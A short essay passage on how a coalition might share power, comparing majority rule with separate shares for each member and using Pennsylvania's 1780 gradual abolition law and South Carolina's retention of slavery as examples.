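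The form of dilution matters more to them. A majority vote can leave a minority of 1% with nothing, whether its values are cruel or admirable. A separate share lets it put its ideas into practice where others can see the results, as Pennsylvania did when it passed a law for the gradual abolition of slavery in 1780. But South Carolina used its separate share to keep slavery. To get the benefit without the cruelty, a coalition would have to give each member a separate share and forbid it to kill, enslave or imprison the people who live there, and the members most likely to break that rule would have the strongest reason to veto it.
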